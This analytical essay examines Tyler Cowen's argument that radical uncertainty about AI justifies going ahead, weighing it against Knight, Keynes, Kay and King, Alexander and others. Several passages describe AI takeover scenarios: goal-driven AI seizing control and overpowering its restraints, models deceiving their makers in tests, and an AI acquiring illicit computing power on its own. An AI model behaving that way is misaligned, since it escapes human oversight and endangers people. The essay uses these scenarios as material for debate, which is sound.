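# Tyler Cowen and economists on radical uncertainty and the probability of AI doom

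## Cowen's argument and the economics of unmeasurable uncertainty

Tyler Cowen is an American economist at George Mason University and faculty director of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. He co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, hosts the podcast *Conversations with Tyler* and directs Emergent Ventures, a philanthropic project. On 27 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, he published a short essay on whether advanced artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. He argued that nobody can know, that predictions of catastrophe should therefore not impress us much, and that society should go ahead with AI.

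An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, comparably bad loss of humanity's future. Worries about such a risk from AI usually centre on the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will pursue aims its makers never intended. Alignment is the research problem of preventing that. Many people who follow the subject state a p(doom), their own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. These figures are hard to compare because one person may mean extinction this century and another may mean any permanent loss of human control, at any time.

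A p(doom) is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and a person can hold one without having counted past catastrophes. On an interpretation that goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, a credence describes the odds at which a person would bet. Someone with a credence of 10% in an event would pay up to ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, though nobody could collect on a ticket for human extinction. The rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong and related blogs, are the most inclined to attach credences to everything, including things that have never happened. They were discussing danger from AI more than a decade before ChatGPT. Their best-known writer on the subject, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is the "Eliezer" of Cowen's essay, expects AI much smarter than people to kill everyone if companies build it with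 anything like present methods.

### The post of March 2023

Cowen begins his Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) by saying that nearly all Americans have spent their whole lives under American hegemony, in relative physical safety, and without truly radical technological change. He calls this living in a bubble "outside of history". He thinks AI is about to end the technological calm, and that the wars and threats around Ukraine and Taiwan may end the hegemony and safety. He expects panic, disorientation and large swings of fortune, but thinks the good will considerably outweigh the bad.

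Cowen then argues from history that no one at the start of printing, fossil fuels or fire had any real idea of the changes they would bring. People can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, imperfectly, but not the medium- or long-term effects. Printing helped to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen is willing to count the Wars of Religion among its harms. He would still take the printing press "in a heartbeat". His argument combines two claims, that nobody foresaw the consequences and that they were good on balance. Only the second gives a reason to go ahead with AI, and its force depends on how well these cases serve as precedents for AI, which is a historical question.

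The failures of foresight lead Cowen to a stance he calls radical agnosticism, which holds that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He does not rebut any particular argument for doom, because he thinks that arguing on the pessimists' terms would concede too much by accepting that people can work out the distant future through argument.

Cowen also offers an explanation for why clever people end up frightened. Destruction, he argues, is easier than creation, and easier to describe. Someone who thinks about the future from a blank slate can picture everything breaking more easily than how it would keep holding together. So the longer they argue, the gloomier their conclusions become, and the arguing gives them "an illusion of predictability". At some point, Cowen writes, one's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to take over.

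Cowen names Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper without explaining their arguments. Hayek held that markets and other social orders work through the adjustments of millions of people, each with scraps of knowledge that no single mind could assemble. If he is right, a lone thinker will tend to miss the responses that hold a society together, because nobody could list them in advance. Popper argued more formally, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that no one can predict the course of history. History depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and no one can predict future knowledge by scientific methods, since predicting it would mean already having it. Both arguments give Cowen some support, though less than he needs. People may adjust in unforeseen ways and save a society from a danger that looks fatal on paper, but new discoveries may also create dangers that no one predicted. Popper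 also advised piecemeal reform, in steps small enough for people to notice and correct their mistakes.

Cowen also mocks the "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories" first discussed on LessWrong eleven years earlier. The joke has a serious point, because a long argument can be unlikely to hold even when each step is likely. If each of nine steps has an 80% chance of being right given the steps before it, the whole argument has a 0.8⁹, or about 13%, chance of being right. At 95% per step, the chance is 63%, so the number of steps settles little by itself. This calculation also means going back to assigning probabilities.

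The practical half of the essay starts from an objection: would you board a plane if you had radical uncertainty about whether it could land? Cowen replies that we can't avoid radical uncertainty by forgoing AI, because the old stasis will end with or without it. The question is then whether "we at least get something for our trouble". This is a step in decision theory, although he does not present it as one. If the uncertainty is equally bad under both options, it gives no reason to prefer either, and the benefits we can foresee decide the choice. The argument therefore depends on the premise that stasis is unavailable and the assumption that the uncertainty is equally bad with or without AI.

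The benefits Cowen sees are more freely available intelligence, help with other existential risks, and longer American hegemony while Americans lead in AI. He argues that waiting would bring "a 'more Chinese' version of the alignment problem", and he sees no prospect of an international agreement when governments cannot revive the World Trade Organization or end the war in Ukraine. He also asks what kind of civilisation turns away from more intelligence. Several of these claims are forecasts, and the ones about hegemony and rivalry with China extend well beyond the short term, the only period in which he accepts that people can predict anything.

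Cowen therefore concludes that "we should take the plunge", and adds that we already have. He still favours constructive work on alignment, of the kind people do to improve every technology, and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures. When the Free Press, an online publication, reprinted his essay that May, its editor introduced it as an argument that AI "cannot and will not be stopped". But the essay also recommends going ahead with AI, and that advice would be pointless if nobody could stop it.

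The weakest point in Cowen's Marginal Revolution post is his description of existential risk from AI as "indeed a distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine. Calling a possibility distant means calling it improbable. Cowen gives no number, but the word rules out a credence of 50% and presumably one of 20%, which is more than a strict agnostic could rule out. He is more direct in an interview excerpted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, where he says he has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". Cowen therefore seems to have a low p(doom) that he declines to write down. The blogger Scott Alexander went further and accused him of the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, Alexander's name for inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen".

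### Knight and Keynes

Cowen uses the phrase "radical uncertainty" without crediting anyone, and the thinkers he names are Hayek and Popper. Connecting his post with the economics of unmeasurable uncertainty is therefore an interpretation. It is plausible because he has since written a book on the greatest economists and has talked on the Dwarkesh Podcast about what Hayek, Keynes and others contribute to thinking about AI and risk. Earlier writers on unmeasurable uncertainty were also more careful than Cowen is in the post about what follows when nobody can calculate the odds.

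In the textbook account of a rational decision, a person compares options by their expected value:

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Each v is the value of one possible outcome and each p is its probability. To do the sum, the person needs a complete list of outcomes, with a value and a probability for each. Economists who write about uncertainty have asked what happens when some of this information is missing.

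Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) is the classic treatment of unmeasurable uncertainty. Knight used the word "risk" for situations where the probability can be measured, either from the structure of the situation, as with a fair die, or by counting similar cases, as when an insurer counts house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases that can't validly be grouped with others, so that there is nothing to count. One of his examples of risk was the bursting of bottles in champagne production. A steady share of bottles burst, so the producer treats the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such figure to use. Insurers will not cover the decision, and in Knight's theory profit is what is left over for the people who bear this kind of uncertainty.

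Readers who cite Knight against numerical forecasts tend to leave out his next point, that the manufacturer still estimates how the expansion will turn out and probably also estimates how far to trust that first estimate. Knight thought these judgements were very important in practice, and he allowed that people can assess someone's powers of judgement from that person's record. He did not want anyone to confuse these guesses with an insurer's tables, but he never suggested that people should, or could, do without them. A p(doom) of 15% is an estimate in Knight's sense, so his distinction is a good reason not to treat it as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the figure is meaningless.

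John Maynard Keynes put it more bluntly in a 1937 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, written to defend his *General Theory*. His examples of uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years on, and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability about such things: "We simply do not know." He considered the weather only moderately uncertain, life expectancy only slightly so, and roulette not uncertain at all. His example of a new invention is close to Cowen's subject.

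Keynes was at least as interested in how people act under this uncertainty, since they have to act anyway. They assume that the present is a much better guide to the future than past experience justifies, treat current prices as a correct summary of future prospects, and copy one another. These conventions let business carry on, but they can collapse suddenly because they have little basis. Cowen describes the same habit of projecting the present forward in his opening, where Americans mistake a long calm for the normal state of the world.

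Keynes's earlier book, *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), gives Cowen some support for calling catastrophe a "distant possibility". Keynes argued that many probabilities have no numerical value but that people can still rank some of them, so one may judge an event less likely than another without being able to say how likely either is. Cowen's phrase is legitimate as a ranking of this kind, but he needs grounds for it. The failure of Gutenberg's contemporaries to foresee the Reformation gives no reason to rank catastrophe low rather than high.

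### Kay and King's radical uncertainty

After the Second World War, most economists dropped Knight's distinction. They followed Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage in holding that a consistent person can always assign a personal probability to anything uncertain. John Kay, a British economist, and Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England during the 2008 financial crisis, wrote *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) to revive the distinction.

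They divide uncertainty into resolvable and radical. A person can resolve uncertainty about a half-forgotten state capital by looking it up. They also count uncertainty about a roulette wheel as resolvable, because people know the probability distribution, if not the next number. Radical uncertainty is uncertainty that neither data nor calculation can turn into known probabilities. Vagueness, ignorance and badly defined questions all contribute to it, and the list of outcomes is often incomplete. Knight's manufacturer lacks the p's in the sum above but at least knows what success and failure would look like. A person facing radical uncertainty may not know how many terms the sum has.

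Kay and King also use the intelligence analyst Gregory Treverton's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has clear rules and one right answer. NASA's engineers faced a puzzle when they sent a probe on a journey of more than six years to orbit Mercury, because the equations of planetary motion are well known and do not change, and the planets do not react to what people believe about them. A mystery is not clearly defined and has no agreed solution, and people's beliefs about it can change how it turns out. Most questions in business and politics are mysteries, and the social consequences of a new technology presumably are too.

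For mysteries, Kay and King recommend starting with "What is going on here?" and working towards a story instead of a probability distribution. They call this story a reference narrative, meaning an account of how a person or organisation realistically expects things to go. They define risk as the possibility that events depart from that narrative in a damaging way. Risk therefore differs from person to person, and a good decision-maker looks for what could make the story fail and invites others to criticise it.

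Cowen's approach is less like Kay and King's here. He has a reference narrative, in which AI resembles printing and brings great upheaval and a large net gain. But he tells readers not to be "suckered into taking their bait" when others argue over the details, whereas Kay and King would want to hear from people who know those details.

### Numbers and the raid on Abbottabad

Kay and King's favourite illustration is Barack Obama's decision in 2011 to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where a man who might be Osama bin Laden was living. Obama's advisers gave him probabilities from about 30% to 95% that the man was bin Laden, and Obama remarked that it was fifty-fifty. Kay and King insist he meant that he did not know, not that the probability was 0.5. They praise him for making a decision without blending the estimates into one figure.

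Tom Chivers, a science journalist who reviewed the book for UnHerd, thought this was wrong. He starts with a crude calculation. Pakistan has about 32 million households, so if bin Laden was somewhere in the country, a house picked at random had about a one in 32 million chance of being the right one. Analysts can start from this base rate and use their judgement to raise it to whatever the sightings, intercepted messages and odd deliveries seem to support.

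Chivers's calculation can be taken a step further. To move from one in 32 million to 30%, the evidence has to multiply the odds by roughly 14 million; to reach 95%, it has to multiply them by roughly 600 million. The most confident and most doubtful advisers therefore disagreed by a factor of about 44 on the strength of the evidence, but agreed that it was enormously strong. An adviser who said "I don't know" would convey none of this, because the same answer applies equally well to any other house in Pakistan.

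The size of the disagreement may not have mattered for the decision either. If B is the gain from a raid that finds bin Laden, C the harm from a raid on the wrong man, and p the probability that he is there, the raid is worth it when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). If Obama judged the gain to be three times the harm, the threshold was 25%, and even the lowest of the advisers' estimates was above it. If he weighed the two equally, the threshold was 50%, and the disagreement mattered. So Kay and King may be right that he didn't need a single number, but he did need some idea of the range, which the advisers' percentages gave him.

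Chivers also cites the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting programme, whose best forecasters outperformed CIA analysts. Kay and King argue that its methods suit only well-defined questions with listed answers and leave no room for the unexpected. Chivers replies in UnHerd with the project's forecast for the Bolivian presidency, which gave four named candidates between 16% and 31% each and kept 3% for "Someone else or another outcome". Three per cent may be too little, but forecasters can raise it. Kay and King say the sensible answer to whether there will be another global financial crisis within ten years is "I don't know". Chivers instead starts from 20%, because he counts perhaps two such crises in the past century. He also finds it odd that they prefer "likely" to "60% likely", since a forecaster who says only "likely" can never be shown to be wrong.

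Most of this seems right, but how far it applies to Cowen's subject is less clear. Chivers concedes that a forecaster must be able to define the question, and "will AI have caused human extinction by 2100?" is definable enough. But the forecaster has no count of earlier cases comparable to the 32 million households, and must choose a starting point from doubtful analogies. The later adjustments are also larger and harder to check than a report of someone buying too many groceries. Tetlock's forecasters, moreover, earned their standing on large numbers of questions that were settled within months or a few years. Knight's position fits the case better than either side's, because people can make the estimate and it is worth having, but it does not carry the authority of an insurer's table.

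### Robustness and the plunge

Even if Kay and King are right and Chivers is wrong, Cowen's policy does not follow. Kay and King advise anyone facing radical uncertainty to choose robust and resilient strategies. A robust strategy turns out tolerably across many futures, including ones the planner did not think of, and a resilient organisation recovers after things go badly. Chivers explains much of this idea by saying that you should be able to afford to lose whatever you bet, even if the bet seems good.

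The plunge looks doubtful by that test. A household can recover from a bad investment and a country from a banking crisis, but extinction would leave nobody to recover, so staking humanity is the clearest case of risking a ruinous loss. Cowen could reply that refusing AI may be the fragile choice, since he thinks it will help against other existential risks. He also describes America's decentralised society as one that people "designed/tolerated" for plunges of this sort, which is in effect a claim about resilience. Defending these replies would involve comparing how likely and how bad various futures are, and an appeal to radical uncertainty does not provide that defence. Applying the test to AI catastrophe extends the principles of *Radical Uncertainty* and does not report what Kay or King thinks about AI.

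### Cowen in 2026

Cowen now writes about AI mostly for The Free Press, and with more confidence about its course than in 2023. In *An AI Breakthrough that Will Go Down in History*, Cowen (2026) treated 5 February as a historic date because Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that day that AI had done much of the work of programming. He disclosed there that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In March he published "How to Lose the AI Arms Race". The Free Press's summary of that essay restates his 2023 argument about China more sharply, saying that governments may be tempted to put the brakes on AI and that "our enemies won't".

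That summer a friend asked Cowen in a group chat what could stop AI or significantly slow it down. "Not much", he answered. In the Free Press essay that grew out of the exchange, he sees "a clear path for further progress", at a speed that will vary with economic and political circumstances. He grants that there may be a bubble and that one or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt, but he thinks the technology would survive, much as Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. In 2023 he claimed that stasis was not an option; here he forecasts that AI in particular will keep advancing. This forecast is compatible with radical agnosticism, since a person can be confident that a technology will advance and have no idea what it will lead to. But the more definite the forecast of rapid progress, the harder it is to treat all the consequences of that progress as equally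 remote.

Cowen has also turned to how people will live with the technology. Lichtenberg's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026) reports his view that the great difficulty will be adjusting to a new reality, not mass unemployment. In a July column, which he excerpted on Marginal Revolution as *The future belongs to AI maniacs* (2026), he admires the mostly young people who spend hours mastering each new model and use AI agents to run very small companies. But he has kept pressing people who worry about AI risk. By September, as Matthew Yglesias noted in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), Cowen was challenging them to turn their fears into predictions that an investor could trade on.

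## Does not knowing the odds make the danger smaller?

Scott Alexander objected within days to Cowen's inference that AI risk is distant because the future is unforeseeable. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that people had already made the same mistake about when powerful AI would arrive. They assumed it was far off because nobody could know the date, and then AI advanced faster than most of them expected.

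Alexander's main example is a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People wouldn't know what it was going to do, and they wouldn't find that reassuring. He then considers principles that might make ignorance about AI reassuring. One is to start from the fact that no invention has killed humanity so far. This requires deciding which past events resemble AI, and he complains that Cowen gives no argument for one choice over another. Another is to treat a claim as false until someone proves it. Alexander answers with the early weeks of Covid, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus passed between people, although nobody had yet studied the question.

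The principle closest to Cowen's text is that doom is only one possibility among many. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium for their reactor, or they might have died long ago. If someone lists a hundred such possibilities and only one is "the aliens kill all humans", the danger seems to be 1%. If they add another hundred harmless ones, it drops to 0.5%, though nothing about the ship has changed. A pessimist can raise the figure in the same way, by listing death by heat, by poison and by collision as separate items.

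Cowen is right that all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely, but pessimists can accept this because "AI causes human extinction" covers many scenarios. Similarly, any particular date and cause of a person's death is improbable, but the person will certainly die. If there were a thousand equally likely futures and 330 ended in extinction, each future would have a probability of 0.1%, but extinction would have a probability of 33%, which was Alexander's own figure in March 2023.

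### Does ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander goes too far when he says that total ignorance implies a probability of 50%. His example is the question of whether bloxors are greeblic, which uses two words he made up. He concludes that anyone with a different figure for AI must be relying on something besides uncertainty. This rule has the same fault as counting aliens. Keynes gave the standard counterexample in *A Treatise on Probability*: a person who knows nothing about the colour of a book would have to give 50% to red, 50% to black and 50% to blue, which adds up to 150%.

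Giving equal odds to extinction and survival from AI puts extinction at 50%. Splitting survival into permanent AI control and people staying in charge, and giving all three outcomes equal odds, puts extinction at 33% and existential catastrophe, which includes permanent AI control, at 67%. Someone who is ignorant of the odds has no reason to prefer either division. So Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't justify a low number, but it doesn't justify 50% either, and anyone who offers a figure needs other reasons for it.

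Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI news, thinks real agnosticism ought to frighten people. He argues that hardly any of the ways matter could be arranged, or of the minds that could exist and the things they might want, leave room for human beings or for what we value. The Earth suits people because they are the most capable agents on it and have worked to make it suit them. If more capable agents take over that work, he expects most outcomes to be bad for people, which makes survival the unlikely outcome that needs a special explanation.

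Part of this is scenario-counting again, with possible minds instead of possible aliens. Most conceivable minds may not care about us at all, but companies do not pick minds at random. They train models on human writing and reward behaviour that people like. Optimists and pessimists about alignment disagree about whether that gives the models safe aims, and an agnostic can't assume that it fails.

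Mowshowitz also has an argument that involves no counting. He says people will give goals to systems that are smarter and faster than they are and that can copy themselves. Taking control of the future is a good way to achieve almost any ambitious goal, so such systems will tend to take control. This assumes that AI will act as an agent, that it will overpower people and any institutions and other AI systems they use to restrain it, and that its goals will differ from ours in ways that matter. These assumptions may all be true, but they are claims about how AI works and can't be derived from agnosticism about AI. Mowshowitz seems to recognise this, since he shares Cowen's enthusiasm for ordinary tools and for models at the level of GPT-4, and disagrees with him only about AI beyond some threshold of capability.

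### What remains of Cowen's argument

Cowen called Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained that Alexander had ignored China, the point that AI is happening anyway, and "Hayek and the category of Knightian uncertainty". So Cowen did use Knight's idea to support his position, although his original post had not mentioned Knight. He also suggested that people can't make AI safer until they see more of the progress. Alexander responded again, and noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* that the two were partly arguing about whether he had misread Cowen.

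Several of these complaints are about what to do, so a person could accept them and still put the risk at 50%. Mowshowitz illustrates this with hypothetical numbers he does not endorse. If building AGI quickly in America had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and letting China build it had a 75% chance, going first might be the better choice, but it would still be the most dangerous thing anyone had ever done. He responds similarly to Cowen's remark that we will face radical uncertainty anyway. If everyone must eventually board a plane that may not land, he argues, engineers should use the time before boarding to make the plane safer.

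Cowen is on firmer ground if he means that uncertainty should weaken our trust in any particular argument for doom. Let w be the probability that such an argument is sound, and suppose that catastrophe is certain if it is. Let f be the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. Then:

p(doom) = w + (1 − w)f

If each step of the nine-step argument in Cowen's joke has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold, w, is about 13%. The other number needed is f, the chance of doom if the argument fails. With f at 1%, p(doom) is 14%, and with f at 50% it is 57%. Doubting the argument moves the estimate towards f, so the doubt is comforting only to someone who already has a reason to think f is low, as Cowen does from his reading of history.

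A reader commenting on Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) offered a better version of Cowen's case, in which Cowen thinks our civilisation depends on being optimistic about Knightian uncertainty and letting people act on their own judgement, and that we should keep doing what has worked. This argument defends a policy and doesn't depend on ignorance lowering any probability. Societies that let people try things before anyone could prove them safe have done well, so the case for an exception has to be very good. I think this is the version that survives Alexander's criticism. But it depends on whether AI is similar enough to the inventions for which the policy worked well, and a policy that has worked for centuries can still fail once in a way that nobody recovers from.

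### Whether to name a number

Alexander wanted to know whether "distant" meant 33%, 5% or 1%. The classic argument that Cowen must have such a figure comes from Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated degrees of belief as betting prices. Suppose a man will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. A bookmaker can sell him both for $1.20, and he will collect only $1. If he values each ticket at 30 cents, the bookmaker can buy both from him for 60 cents and collect the dollar. The man avoids a certain loss only if his two prices add up to a dollar, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 1.

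This argument doesn't settle which probability to hold, since credences of 1% and 99% both pass the test. It also assumes that a person would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. Someone might buy the catastrophe ticket only below 1 cent and sell it only above 33 cents, with matching prices for the opposite ticket, and no bookmaker could guarantee him a loss. He holds a set of probabilities, from 1% to 33%, without choosing one.

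A number may still be useful in conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* treats it as a quick way to find out what to argue about, since someone at a leading AI company who answers "less than 1%" needs a different conversation from someone who answers "80%". Yudkowsky is less keen, even though his own estimate is among the highest. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* lists, among other objections, that people with the same number may have very different models, and that the useful quantity is the chance of doom given a particular action. Two people at 30% might want opposite policies if one fears a careless race between companies and the other fears that a single government will control the technology.

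Ngo, an AI safety researcher, traces many of these quarrels to two conventions for reporting beliefs. Under what he calls inside-view norms, people report what their model of the world implies. Under Knightian norms, they first adjust for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. A person who sees almost no way for humanity to survive might put the chance of doom at 90% under the first convention and at 50% or 10% under the second. When a speaker uses the first and a listener assumes the second, the listener takes the number as a boast about predicting the future and stops paying attention to the reasons for it. Ngo says this happened in his own debate with Yudkowsky.

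Ngo also suggests dividing an answer into true, false and "wrong question". Someone in 1923 who asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years might not have known how to classify a future in which all humans are digital. Someone two centuries ago who asked which science would be moving fastest in 2023 could not have listed computer science as a possible answer. If a person rates "AI will cause an existential catastrophe" as 30% true, 20% false and 50% wrong question, their p(doom) is 30% when the last part is counted as false and 80% when it is counted as true. Ngo admits that people usually count it as false, on the grounds that the other side has the burden of proof, and he calls this unprincipled. Cowen does much the same when he treats unimaginable futures as mostly safe.

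### Whether evidence can settle it

In February 2026 a rationalist writer argued that probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are "non-canonical". A probability is canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it as evidence comes in. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical even if nobody has seen such an impact, because everyone accepts the same orbital mechanics and each new observation narrows the estimate. People who disagree about AI doom disagree about the underlying mechanism.

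The argument uses Bayes' rule in its odds form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if doom is coming, divided by how probable it is if doom is not. If two people start by putting the probability of doom at 10% and 90%, evidence with a ratio of 1,000 would bring them to about 99.1% and 99.99%, so they would nearly agree. But if another year without disaster is equally likely whether or not doom is coming, the ratio is 1 and their estimates don't change. Some news may even drive them further apart. When a company's new model finds many security flaws, one person may see a step towards catastrophe and the other a better way to protect software.

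Nobody can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential" in any finite time, because a recovery might always come later. This is a fair complaint about broad definitions of existential risk, but it doesn't affect questions such as whether any human beings will be alive in 2100. The claim that evidence cannot separate the theories is also too strong as a general rule. Theories of doom and of safety often differ on how frequently models will deceive their makers in tests, or whether training that works on weak systems will keep working on stronger ones. The writer's own remedy relies on such differences. The writer proposes that opponents agree in advance on an observable event that would precede disaster, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own, and on which way it should move their estimates. These arguments don't favour Cowen, because a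 low p(doom) is as non-canonical as a high one.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* reaches a similar verdict by comparing p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Had he doubled the figure, the records would have shown his mistake. The essay's test of a useful probability is "whether the world can correct it", and p(doom) fails because a person who says 30% can claim to have been right whether or not AI goes well. The same is true of a single 30% forecast of rain, but a weather forecaster builds up a record over many days, which nobody can do with extinctions.

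So far this is Knight's distinction between an estimate and an insurer's table. The essay then says that institutions can act without the number. Governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They fund several approaches at once, look for cheap and reversible measures, and set thresholds for observable harm. This is sensible, but the decision still depends on probability. Anyone who decides that a measure is worth its cost has judged that the danger is likely enough to justify it, even if that judgement is only "more than a few per cent".

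The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, questions whether p(doom) is useful. He describes a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the company needed to know whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles, and its planners had not considered that. A correct p(doom) might be just as unhelpful, since it wouldn't tell anyone which failure to guard against. Harford sees more use in a project involving Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters of various sizes, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand deaths. People can observe losses on that scale and may learn from them about larger ones. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5%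 by 2050.

### Acting on a range of probabilities

The philosopher Richard Chappell tries to justify precautions without settling on a probability. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, he argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is only a matter of time, and that nobody can reasonably give it less than a 1% chance of arriving within five years or be confident that humanity would long survive it. He concludes that such a risk calls for urgent research and precautionary measures, though he leaves their form open. His 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, so the chance of catastrophe could be well below it. One commenter also objected that a large danger is a poor target for effort if nobody knows how to reduce it.

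*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a liberal state should not use controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject to justify limiting people's freedom. It recommends policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader on AI Snake Oil asked why policies shouldn't also have to do so if the risk is high.

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends heavily on the rule for deciding. Suppose, with invented figures, that going ahead with AI carries a chance p of losing 100, and that a precaution halves this chance but brings a sure loss of 2. If we compare average losses, going ahead loses 100p and the precaution loses 2 + 50p, so the precaution is better when p is above 4%. If the possible loss were 10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.04%, which is why Chappell can rely on such small probabilities.

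Suppose someone can't narrow p down further than 1% to 33%. One rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, is to judge each option by its worst expected result across that range. Going ahead scores −33 and the precaution −18.5, so this rule favours the precaution. The economist Truman Bewley proposed in the 1980s that people keep to the status quo unless a change is better at every probability in the range. If the status quo is a world in which companies are already building AI, Bewley's rule favours going ahead, because at 1% going ahead loses 1 and the precaution loses 2.5. If the status quo is a world without AGI, the same rule favours the precaution.

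Precautions can also do harm. A pause might let a more reckless rival take the lead, as Cowen fears, or delay a technology that would have prevented some other disaster. Suppose the precaution has a chance q, from zero to 40%, of causing a separate loss of 50. The table gives the expected results at both ends of the range for p.

| | p = 1% | p = 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | −1 | −33 |
| Precaution, q = 0 | −2.5 | −18.5 |
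| Precaution, q = 40% | −22.5 | −38.5 |

The worst case for the precaution is now −38.5, so the rule that earlier led to the precaution now leads to going ahead. The result changed because there is more uncertainty about the precaution, not because anyone has learned anything reassuring about AI. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't support either going ahead or pausing.

With these figures, the precaution is better on average whenever p exceeds q by more than four percentage points. The value of q will vary widely between precautions. It is probably low for alignment research, some of which Cowen has funded, and may be high for a pause by one country alone, which he opposes. He could be right about both, but he has to judge that the pause is more dangerous than the technology, and that judgment is a forecast about the long-term results of AI.

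## What past technologies and past forecasts show

Cowen argues for going ahead with AI because nobody foresaw what fire or printing would do, and both did far more good than harm. Mowshowitz agrees that they were good, as he thinks nearly all inventions have been, but he thinks people could have foreseen some of their effects. In his view, someone watching people learn to use fire couldn't have predicted the details, but could have guessed that they would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. An observer early in the Industrial Revolution could likewise have guessed that the countries that mastered industry would dominate the rest.

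The broad effects of past technologies are easy to predict in hindsight. Mowshowitz cites the myth of Prometheus, in which the gods forbid humans fire because it would let humans displace them. But the Greeks told that story hundreds of thousands of years after people had mastered fire, when they could see its effects. Broad predictions made at the time have a mixed record. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons correctly expected more efficient engines to increase demand for coal, but he wrongly expected expensive coal to end Britain's growth because he underestimated coal's substitutes.

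The atomic bomb is a better example for Mowshowitz's side. In June 1945, before the first test, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off a nuclear arms race, and an arms race followed. Cowen is therefore wrong that no one can foresee such things. But well-informed pessimists have also been wrong. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years, and nobody used one in war in that time.

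### Choosing the comparison

Fire was good for the people who controlled it and bad for many of the animals they hunted or displaced. If AI is like fire, its effect on us depends on whether we are in the position of the people or the animals. Alexander made a similar point in Astral Codex Ten using two reference classes, the sets of past cases from which forecasters take base rates. An optimist can count about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, and put the risk near 0%. A pessimist can point to about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and put the risk near 100% because the earlier species died out each time. Rationalists call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

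The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids such extreme figures. If something has happened k times in n cases, the estimate for the next case is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

The hundred inventions then imply a risk of about 1%, and the dozen species imply about 93%. Giving the species comparison 10% of the weight and the inventions the rest puts the risk at 10%, while weighting them equally puts it at 47%. The result depends almost entirely on the weighting, and counting more inventions or more extinct species doesn't help to choose it.

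Both counts also have faults. Nobody would be left to record an invention that killed everyone, so any survivor who counts will find none. For the other count, some early human species may have evolved into later ones instead of losing a contest with them, and modern humans interbred with Neanderthals. Chimpanzees still exist, although people are cleverer and could take their forests at any time. However, a human future on those terms would also count as an existential catastrophe.

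A reference class is a good guide when its members share whatever causes the outcome. An insurer groups wooden houses together because wood burns. Inventions have mostly turned out well because people decided how to use them and had time to correct the harm. Later human species probably displaced earlier ones because they multiplied on their own and needed the same food and land. Whether advanced AI is more like an invention or a later human species depends on whether it will pursue aims of its own and, if it does, whether people will be able to correct it. Choosing the right history therefore requires the same arguments about how AI works that Cowen wanted history to replace.

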